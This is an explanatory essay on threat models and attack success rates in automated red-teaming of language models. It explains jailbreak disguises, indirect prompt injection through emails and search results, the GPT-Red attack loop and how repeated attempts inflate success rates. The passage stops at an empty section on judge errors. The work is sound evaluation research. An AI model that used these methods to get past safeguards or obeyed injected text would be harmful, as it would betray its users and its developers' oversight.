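# Attack success rates and real attackers: threat models in automated red-teaming of AI systems

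## Attack success rates, threat models and kinds of attacker

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, and products built on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and "agents", which can also browse the web, read files, run code or send messages for a user. Developers want to know before release whether an outsider could get such a system to explain how to make a weapon or hand over somebody's private email. Paying people to try this is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use programs instead. They report how often the program succeeds as a percentage, called the attack success rate (ASR).

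The term "red team" predates its use in AI and used to have a narrower meaning. The *red team* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities against an organisation. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines red-teaming more loosely, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. Under this definition, the tester doesn't have to imitate anyone. Finding a flaw by a method no criminal would use is still good red-teaming, but readers would be wrong to treat the resulting attack success rate as a forecast of what real attackers will do.

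### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up throughout automated red-teaming. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user.

A user jailbreaks a model by getting it to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the user might disguise a request for help with making a virus spread more easily as a scene in a novel. Vassilev and colleagues list many other disguises, including role-play, translation into a less common language, and encodings that the model can read but its safety training never covered. A disguise that works for most harmful requests in a domain is a universal jailbreak, and whoever finds it can share it with people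 who could not have found it themselves.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is asked to process through the same channel. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, one of the emails tells the assistant to forward certain messages to an address the attacker controls, and the assistant obeys. This is an *indirect* injection because the attacker never used the assistant. Some researchers also speak of direct injection, where the user types in text meant to override the developer's instructions, though this differs little from a jailbreak.

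The amount of feedback an attacker gets matters for any comparison with real attackers. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot reads every reply and can try again within seconds, but someone who plants a sentence on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it, unless the stolen data arrives.

### From an attack loop to a percentage

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats automated red-teaming as a search problem rather than a matter of writing prompts, which is a fair description of these methods in general. A typical set-up has an attacker program, a target, and a judge that decides whether the target's response counts as a success. In an early version, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), one language model refined prompts against another. The attacking model had the full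 history of the exchange and, with each new prompt, wrote a short assessment of whether it improved on the earlier ones.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For example, the goal might be to make an agent that is searching the web for a user send private data somewhere it should not go.

1. Propose: GPT-Red writes a candidate text and saves it to a file.
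2. Test: the test harness (the software that runs the experiment) puts the text into one search result and lets the target carry on from there.
3. Score: judge models assess what the target did, and the harness returns their feedback, often with a record of the target's actions.
4. Revise: GPT-Red edits the file in the light of the feedback and submits it again.

The cycle repeats until GPT-Red settles on a final attack or runs out of time. Nasr and colleagues find the same four steps in methods that look quite different. Gradient methods use the target model's internal numbers to work out which changes in wording would help. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model after each score, and genetic algorithms mutate candidate attacks in search of better ones. A person who tries attacks by hand and learns from the results follows the same steps. Any of these methods becomes an *adaptive*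 attack once its designer adjusts it to the defence being tested.

Repeating the procedure over many goals gives an attack success rate (ASR). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the ASR as the fraction of attacks judged successful and formally treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability. The judge can be a person, a second language model, or a crude check for certain words in the reply. A lenient judge raises the rate even when the attack and the target stay the same.

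The attack success rate also depends on what counts as one attack. Imagine a test with 200 goals and ten attempts at each, or 2,000 attempts in all. The judge marks 120 attempts as successful, spread across 80 goals. The success rate is 6% if it is measured per attempt and 40% if it is measured per goal. Wallace and colleagues use a per-goal rate, counting a test case as a success if at least one attack on it succeeds. This rate can rise but not fall as more attempts are made at each goal.

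Rehearsal also makes attempts harder to count. If a tester scores only the final attack, a success can look like a single try even if it followed dozens of discarded drafts. This may be realistic, since an attacker who wants to plant text where somebody else's assistant will read it could first practise on her own copy of the same product. But she would need a copy and would have to know which product her victim uses.

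### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who attacks, for what goal, and under what conditions. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge. To compare a test with real attackers, it helps to use a more detailed list: goal, access, knowledge, feedback, attempts, cost, and exposure to detection.

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. GPT-Red's goals in training included sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an attack that works through staged conversation, takes its goals from public lists of harmful requests. A real attacker usually wants the model's output as a means to a further goal, such as making money from a phishing email.

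Access means what the attacker can read or change. GPT-Red may change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unimportant files, but not the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. Wallace and colleagues use automatic checks to reject any attack that breaks these limits, because a program rewarded for success will otherwise edit parts of the test that no outsider could reach. For jailbreaks, access depends mainly on whether the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but users of a commercial chatbot can only type messages to it.

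Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original document that will contain its text, whereas a stranger who plants text on a public web page would seldom know what the user had just asked.

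Feedback is what the attacker receives after each attempt. It may be the model's reply alone, or the reply together with the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text. A search program can use those probabilities to judge whether it is getting closer to success, even when every attempt fails. GPT-Red often receives them. *AMT-X* (2026), which attacks chatbots over several turns of conversation, treats part of its attacker's equipment as belonging to the test harness and notes that a real-world attacker would not ordinarily have it.

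The number of attempts varies widely between tests. *ContextualJailbreak* limits the number of queries for each harmful goal. GCG, a well-known gradient method, is at the high end. Nasr and colleagues describe it as taking 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 queries to produce one suffix of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) that the attacker adds to a request.

An attacker's resources include money, computing power, skill and time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. This assumption suits their question, but it leaves open whether anyone outside a laboratory would find an attack worth these resources.

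Tests most easily leave out the attacker's risk of detection. The threat model for GPT-Red covers attack surface, knowledge, access and objectives, but not the risk of being caught. In deployment that risk can be large. Vassilev and colleagues describe providers who log activity, ban users whose intentions appear malicious, check identities and cap the number of queries. An attacker's exposure to these measures depends on where the model runs. The *ContextualJailbreak* attacker may query a commercial service or an open model on a local machine, where there is no provider to detect the attack.

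### Optimised and opportunistic attackers

An opportunistic attacker uses a low-effort, known method and moves on when it fails, like a man who walks down a street at night trying car doors and takes the coins from the first car that opens. An optimised attacker searches systematically for a way into a chosen target and adjusts to its defences. For example, a thief who wants one particular racing bicycle might find out which lock the owner uses, buy the same lock, practise until she can open it in under a minute, and come back when the owner is at work.

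A casual attacker copies a jailbreak from a forum, pastes it in, and gives up or tries another chatbot when the model refuses. A persistent attacker might run an attack loop against one product for a week. A search-based red-team test is much more like the persistent attack than the casual one. Blocking last month's popular jailbreaks will stop many casual attackers but may hardly slow persistent ones.

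These are the ends of a range, and more than one thing varies along it. SEI's *Opportunistic vs targeted cyberattacks* (2021), a company's introduction to the subject, distinguishes attackers who want "just someone or something" from those who want you in particular. Axis' *Targeted or random?*, a guide from a security vendor, uses two scales, one from random to targeted and one from casual to persistent. The second scale is useful because a gang that sends fraudulent emails may spend years improving its methods without caring whom it hits.

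Attackers can also use tools that other people developed. Computer Weekly, covering a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an organised industry that sells intrusion to customers, both off the shelf and made to order. RUSI's *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, a commentary from a London defence institute, argues that criminals have begun to adopt techniques more typical of states. Both sources concern ordinary hacking, so they apply to attacks on AI models only by analogy. The analogy seems a good one for jailbreaks, though, because a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy. Once one patient person has found it, many less patient people can use it for as long as it keeps working. If a prompt works on everybody's chatbot, the skill of the person who found it is therefore a poor guide to the skill of the people who will use it.

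### From a success rate to a real harm

Reports of automated tests sometimes go straight from a percentage to a verdict on danger. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) prints an attack success rate in one row of a table and the risk level "Critical" in the next. To get from "this strategy succeeded in X% of tests" to "real attackers can cause this harm", one has to establish five further claims:

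1. The rate is measured correctly.
2. Real attackers have means comparable to those the test gave its attacker.
3. They would choose this route over the others open to them.
4. The attack survives the safeguards around the deployed system.
5. The output helps them do the harm.

The first claim is about the experiment, and an experimenter can do a lot to support it by checking the judge's decisions and reporting how many attempts each goal received. Even then, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. To infer behaviour in deployment from a test, Kaur requires a large enough sample, test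 inputs that represent what the deployed system will meet, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Search-based attacks may not meet the second condition, because a search looks for the inputs that work best and people may send quite different ones.

The other four claims are mostly about people and products, so more test runs won't settle them. Checking whether attackers have the means requires comparing the test's threat model with what is known about their accounts, budgets and skills. Whether they would choose this method depends on their alternatives, such as a model with weaker safeguards, a search engine or an older kind of crime. To learn whether an attack works in deployment, someone has to try it on the product customers use, with its filters and monitoring running. Finding out whether the output helps the attacker requires a study of *uplift*, the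 improvement in people's performance at a harmful task that comes from having the AI system. This last claim is often easier to settle for an indirect prompt injection, because an agent that forwards the right email has already given the attacker what they wanted.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. This reasoning comes from the theory of educational testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts the testing theorist Michael Kane's view that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. The same ASR can be good evidence that a filter has a weakness and poor evidence that criminals will exploit it. Kane also held that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. Even a flawless measurement of the ASR does not support the claim that anyone would bother with the attack.

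*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which quotes Kane on this, adds a difficulty specific to AI. Different groups usually produce the evidence in separate studies, and somebody combines it into an argument later. That argument can fail even if each study is sound. Suppose one study finds that an automated search with 100,000 queries defeats a model's safeguards, and another finds that beginners do better at a dangerous task when they have a model with no safeguards. To conclude from these studies that beginners gain from jailbreaks, we also need reason to think that beginners could run the search or get its results, and that the jailbroken model answers as well as the one without safeguards.

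A gap in the chain leaves the claim of danger unsupported but does not show that it is false. A low success rate does not guarantee safety either. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to actors with more time, resources or luck than the testers had, and that the assessment can change when someone invents a new attack.

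## Theory: which attacker should a test assume?

Anyone who builds an automated attack has to decide how strong to make it. Cryptographers assume an attacker who knows the system thoroughly and will find any weakness it has. Researchers who study crime and deployed products instead ask what a particular attacker wants and what it would take to get it. Both approaches grew out of earlier work on ciphers, image classifiers and ordinary computer crime, so some of the reasoning needs adjusting before it fits a language model.

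### The case for assuming the worst

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a principle that cryptographers still follow, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to defences against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model go wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels that a classifier labels as a dog. They let a defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. If a defence adds the same random numbers to every output, for example, an attacker who knows what an output should have been can find the numbers by subtraction. A chatbot filter that relies on keeping its list of blocked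 phrases secret has a similar weakness, since users can find the phrases by trying them.

The order of moves also favours the attacker. A company releases a model with its safeguards in place, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that if the attacker has to go first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a new model to handle them. This works because any attack method that ignores the details of the defender's model produces inputs of a certain type. Attackers who go second can fit their inputs to the model, so the defender can't predict those inputs from a collection of old attacks. Companies do update their safeguards, but each update gives attackers a new fixed version to study.

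A search also finds failures that ordinary testing misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Security depends on the worst result that any permitted input could produce. This is usually impossible to compute exactly in practice, so the tester has to approximate it with the best attack available. If that attack fails, the tester can't tell from the success rate whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

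Researchers confused the two for years. Some defences against adversarial examples worked by *gradient masking*, disrupting the gradients that standard attacks rely on. Those attacks then failed, but the adversarial examples still existed, and attackers could find them by querying the model from outside or by changing the quantity that the search maximised. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers showed to be weaker than reported. They also describe a warning sign, *hardness inversion*, in which a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. Sound tests would not show this, because an attacker who knows everything about a model can always ignore that knowledge and attack like an outsider. Nasr and colleagues reported similar failures in 2025 for defences of language models.

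Carlini and colleagues therefore consider a test that uses only non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility". Carlini and David Wagner had once tested defences against an attacker who didn't know the defence existed, but only to show that some defences failed even then. By 2019 they regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers not to cite the work in support of testing against such attackers.

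Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, fear that work on language models will repeat this history under harder conditions. An attack on an image can change each pixel by a tiny amount, but an attack on text has to swap whole tokens, and gradients are a poorer guide to those swaps. When they wrote, human jailbreakers still outperformed automated attacks, which typically fell well short of 100% success even against undefended models. They cite a concurrent paper by Rando and colleagues that independently identified similar problems.

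Image researchers could also check their tests by removing all limits on the attacker, who could then simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If the defence still held, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because even unlimited attacks couldn't break them without considerable manual effort. Automated attacks have improved since, but testing still gives only a lower bound on a system's vulnerability, because another attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Only a mathematical proof could give an upper bound, and the methods for producing such proofs already struggled with much smaller models.

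Even a worst-case test needs limits, because an attacker with no constraints could defeat any input filter by altering the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect the designers of a defence to state what the attacker may do, and anyone who claims to have broken it to stay within those limits. Kerckhoffs's principle does not help in choosing the limits.

### Attackers with a motive

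Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences made much the same assumption, that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that nobody could see, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because his viewers want to watch and will put up with the changes. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image makes the whole image himself. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything.

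Gilmer and colleagues ask whether an attacker would prefer a proposed attack to other ways of reaching the same goal, including those that have nothing to do with machine learning. For example, several papers had imagined an attacker who makes self-driving cars crash by adding subtle marks to a stop sign. Designing the marks takes expertise, and they may not work on the actual car. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The same question applies to chatbots. A fraudster who wants a convincing email about an unpaid invoice doesn't need a jailbreak, because he can ask for a polite payment reminder and put in his own bank details.

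Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Their team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users. They judged crude attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. They also noticed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the models, and suggested that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This is meant to raise the *work factor*, the computer security term for the effort an attack takes, until the attack is no longer worth it.

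### When an attack pays

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has tried to say exactly when an attack is worth it. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, begins with a head count. About two billion people used the internet when he wrote. Even if there had been two million attackers, users would have outnumbered them a thousand to one, so most users can't have had a determined attacker of their own. An attacker who is in it for the money needs

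E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average has to include the attacks that fail. The cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money, which Herley thinks people badly underestimate. Banks can reverse most transfers, for instance, so a thief with stolen passwords needs helpers who will accept a reversible payment and send it on in a form that the bank can't recall. Such helpers are scarcer than passwords.

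For attacks on AI systems, it helps to separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of using it. Suppose the search costs F and each of N targets costs a further c. A share y of the targets fall victim, and each victim brings in g. The attack pays if

N × (y × g − c) > F

If the expected takings from one target, y × g, don't exceed c, no number of targets will help.

Two attacks could both have a 100% success rate in the laboratory even though only one would make money. Suppose a search for an attack costs $10,000 and the attacker earns $50 per victim. If the resulting attack works on everyone and costs nothing to reuse, she breaks even at 200 victims and profits after that. If she has to repeat the search for each victim, she loses $9,950 each time, or almost $2 million over 200 victims.

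Small changes to the assumptions shift the break-even point a lot. If collecting the money costs $30 per victim, she needs 500 victims. If reuse is free but only one search in four produces a working attack, the average price of a working attack rises to $40,000 and she needs 800. In every case, she has to reach them before the developer notices and blocks the attack.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost, and *non-scalable* if the cost rises in proportion. He compares the two using a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same money, so the spammer reaches roughly 900,000 times as many. Personal attention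 doesn't raise the success rate nearly enough to make up the difference. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many.

The targeted attacker therefore needs richer victims and a way to identify them. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so attacking most people individually makes no sense. Identifying the others is also hard. In Herley's example, if 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, she must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives a simpler example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's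 dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This is one reason careless users usually avoid harm.

In these terms, a universal jailbreak and a prompt injection that works on every copy of a popular assistant are both scalable attacks. An injection that a search program has to tune to one company's agent, with its own instructions and tools, is closer to guessing the dog's name, and is worthwhile only if that company's data is very valuable. Because the same program can produce either kind of attack, the price of a search is hard to interpret without knowing how many targets the result will work on.

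### The work-averse attacker

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested this kind of reasoning on records of real attacks. Public databases listed some 50,000 software flaws, yet earlier research had found web attackers using only about 100 of them. The paper's explanation is that writing an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw, is expensive, so attackers put off writing a new one while the old one still brings in enough.

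In the model, an exploit works at first on a share θ of N machines and loses ground as people install updates. After time t it works on

N × θ × e^(−λt)

machines, where λ is the rate of patching. A new exploit costs C to build and opens up an additional share of machines, Δθ. The attacker postpones building it if

C / (r × N) > (δ / (λ + δ)) × Δθ

where r is the revenue per machine and δ measures how heavily the attacker discounts future income.

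A second exploit for the same version of the same program gives the attacker access to no new machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker has no reason to build it unless it costs nothing. If new exploits cost nothing, the left-hand side is zero and the attacker never has a reason to wait. This special case is the all-powerful attacker of the worst-case position.

The data came from customers of Symantec, an antivirus company, who had agreed to share records of the attacks its software detected. The records covered more than a million machines for up to three years, and the researchers assembled their data set in July 2013. They looked at pairs of successive attacks, about 2.3 million observations in all, and found that the second attack usually used the same flaw as the first. Attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers also preferred flaws that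 were easy to exploit and rarely used two exploits for one version of a program, although the pattern was less clear for server software. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The code for attacking one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the second exploit had taken almost no extra work.

These results fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Allodi and colleagues concede that perhaps only a few people can write exploits and the rest reuse old ones because they have nothing else, though they find this hard to reconcile with the competitive underground markets where exploits are traded. They could not link attacks to individual attackers, and their standard regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Antivirus records also omit attacks the software failed to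 recognise, which probably include those of the most inventive attackers. The evidence concerns mass attacks on ordinary software more than a decade ago. It gives some reason to expect that people who attack chatbots will be work-averse too, but only observing those people can confirm it.

### Sharing, other motives and cheaper searches

Attackers who put in little effort can still have excellent tools. Allodi and colleagues assume that mass attackers seldom build their own and instead take them from a shared pool, for instance by buying or renting them. In the $10,000 example, the finder could sell her attack to 150 people at $100 each and clear $5,000 without attacking anyone. Each buyer would recover the price after two victims. A tester who leaves out search-based attacks because ordinary criminals wouldn't bother with them overlooks that those criminals could buy an attack someone else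 found. Sharing has drawbacks, though. Herley observes that mass attacks are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competitors.

The profit condition is also of little use in analysing attackers who aren't after money, which is why Herley treats them separately. A government that wants a dissident's messages doesn't need to earn $50 from them. Cost still matters, because the government has a budget and other ways to get what it wants, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it would pay. Allodi and colleagues count any benefit as revenue, including admiration on hacker forums. The formula then still applies, but it is much harder to test, because almost any behaviour is profitable if we assume the attacker values the result enough.

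Costs can also fall. If the search in the example cost $40 instead of $10,000, an attacker could repeat it for every victim and make a $10 profit on each. In Herley's account, the effort of attacking people one at a time protects most of them, and AI could automate that effort.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what might follow for computer networks. A worm or botnet tries the same thing again and again, so a target that withstands one attempt usually withstands them all. Lohn supposes that AI makes every attempt different. If a target has n layers of defence, and each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through all of them is

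1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs, so a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

Attackers who learn from their failures are far more dangerous than those who don't. If a system has 15 layers of defense that each fail one time in 20, Lohn's formulas imply that an attacker who must get past all of them in a single attempt would need about 3 × 10^19 attempts on average. An attacker who can defeat the layers one by one, and keep them defeated, would need only 285. The defender's best hope against the second kind of attacker is detection. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, and the defender repairs every layer after a detection, even 100,000 such attackers together have less than a 5% chance of a single breach. Doubling the number of layers cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

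Lohn's model is mathematical, with no data behind it, and it assumes that the layers fail independently. Filters that rely on similar language models may well share blind spots, so 15 of them could protect much less than 15 independent layers would. Lohn also leaves out sharing among attackers because defenders might be listening, whereas the attackers in the work-averse model depend on sharing. Still, Lohn's model shows how much a laboratory search can gain from detailed feedback (285 attempts rather than 3 × 10^19) and from being able to fail without being detected.

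### Choosing an attacker

A worst-case test can show that an attack exists, but not how often people will use it. If one jailbreak took 250,000 queries and access to the model's weights, and another just adds "for my homework" to the end of the same request, both score 100% if they work every time, although far more people will stumble on the second. Schwinn and colleagues would add computing effort and complexity to the description of an attacker's capabilities, and they regard attackers without limits as more useful for checking a test than as a realistic threat. Measuring effort doesn't show how often an attack will be used, but it lets readers compare the effort required with what an attacker stands to gain.

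Designing tests around today's attackers carries a different risk, because those attackers are responding to today's defences. An attacker has no reason to put subtle marks on a stop sign while knocking it over is easier. If a company blocks every easy route into its product, a harder route becomes the easiest one left. Evtimov and colleagues, who share the practical outlook, criticise fixed benchmarks for holding the attacker's abilities constant when real attackers adapt.

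The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, and Ian Goodfellow is an author of both the Carlini and the Gilmer papers. Carlini and colleagues accept that the usual limit on pixel changes is a poor match for real threats, but they defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails under such a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues are troubled by how often later work has overturned claims of robustness. A tester can satisfy both camps by taking the attacker's goal and permitted actions from a realistic scenario, then searching as hard as possible for attacks that fit them.

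How much a search can cost and still be realistic depends on the attacker. Herley grants that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings, by which he means systems where a failure would be intolerable. A general-purpose chatbot is only partly such a system. Its users include scammers who need 200 victims to cover their costs and, perhaps, someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen and doesn't care what it costs to get. That person may be able to afford a search that is far too expensive for a scammer, so a developer who tests against only one of these attackers will misjudge the threat from the other.

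## Measurement theory: what an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate is uncontroversial as a record of what happened in a test. But people mostly quote success rates to support claims that go beyond the test's particular requests and replies, for instance that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. Statisticians call the number a study produces an *estimate*, and the quantity its readers want to know an *estimand*.

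Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about future patients, so they read the two percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, the comparison would have been invalid no matter how many patients took part. A reasonable medical study would not make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found similar mistakes in well-known research on jailbreaks.

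### A probabilistic threat model

To pin down the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues write a threat model as M = (s, D, C).

- s is the success criterion, a rule that settles for any request and response whether the response counts as harmful.
- D is a distribution of goals, which gives the probability of each harmful request.
- C is the set of conditions, meaning the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

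The estimand is then the attack success probability α, the chance that the system's response meets criterion s when someone draws a request from D and attacks under conditions C. These conditions include access, feedback and the number of attempts.

Nobody can observe α directly. To compute the ASR, testers replace the distribution D with a finite list of requests and the criterion s with a judge. For example, if s is "an expert would say that this response breaks the company's policy", the judge might be a language model given the policy.

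Two ASRs are worth comparing if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that their estimands are comparable, which two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, are not. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures its estimand. Larger samples do little to fix failures to meet either requirement, because these failures are systematic and larger samples reduce random error. An estimand can also be precisely defined and perfectly measured but irrelevant to safety, as it would be if a tester defined harmful behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

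### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and 39% for 50. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates a chance of about 60% for 90 attempts. At 392 attempts the chance is 98%, even though the attack itself has not improved.

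The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Huang and colleagues had proposed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. For comparison, they ran GCG, the gradient method described earlier, for 500 steps per request and judged a single response to the final suffix. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

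The first number is close to the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the second is the probability that one particular response does. GCG may still be the weaker method, but we can't tell from these numbers. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes it generated during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random). The chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose steadily with temperature. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on one attempt, but others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

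Two systems with the same average p can therefore have very different ASRs after repeated attempts. Suppose both have a success rate of 1% for single attempts. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt. On the second, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. After 392 attempts per request, the first system has an ASR of 98% and the second still has 1%.

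Real systems look more like a mixture of attacks with different chances of success. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. Many attacks almost never worked, but others worked often. The ordinary single-attempt ASR is the average of these rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats p as unknown and describes its spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1. When *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied this approach to another attack, a single curve didn't fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the model needed a separate group with no chance of success.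 It is hard to tell whether those requests could ever succeed, since a request with a 0.5% chance per attempt would also fail 100 times in a row about 60% of the time.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out two other limits of the formula. It may not describe adaptive attacks, which learn from their failures, and two attacks with the same number of responses may use very different amounts of computing power.

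Repeated attempts can make an elaborate jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 tries worked. Their baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and many had scored below 0.6. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the apparent effectiveness of some jailbreaks came from the extra tries. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't describe current models, but the same measurement fault would distort results on newer models too.

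An attack success rate measured over many tries can be reasonable, since a patient user can ask the same thing fifty times. But the user has to recognise the successful response herself, whereas in the test a judge picks it out. Someone who gets fifty recipes, only one of which works, may not know which one it is.

The ASR also depends on whether the same jailbreak must be used for every request. Suppose each of ten prompt templates works on a different tenth of the requests. If the tester counts a request as broken when any template works, the ASR is 100%. The best single template scores 10%, which is closer to what a casual attacker gets from copying one prompt off a forum. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the label "Top-1" for both kinds of rate. Testers who pick the best template on the same requests they use to score it also tend to overestimate its success rate, because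 part of its lead may be luck.

### Requests that were never harmful

Another reason some of the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' test were easy is that they were harmless. The requests were supposed to break large AI companies' usage policies, but even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with over 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully.

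They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in one case, seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without giving it enough detail to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. In the notation above, the list of requests was a poor sample from D.

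ASRs are also hard to compare between categories. A model may have a higher ASR for fraud than for hate speech because its safeguards against fraud are weaker, or because the fraud requests on the list are easier to get past the model. Few lists are written to equalise difficulty across categories. If the requests were drawn from those that users send to a deployed system, the comparison would show which kind of harmful request the system grants more often in practice.

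### Errors by the judge

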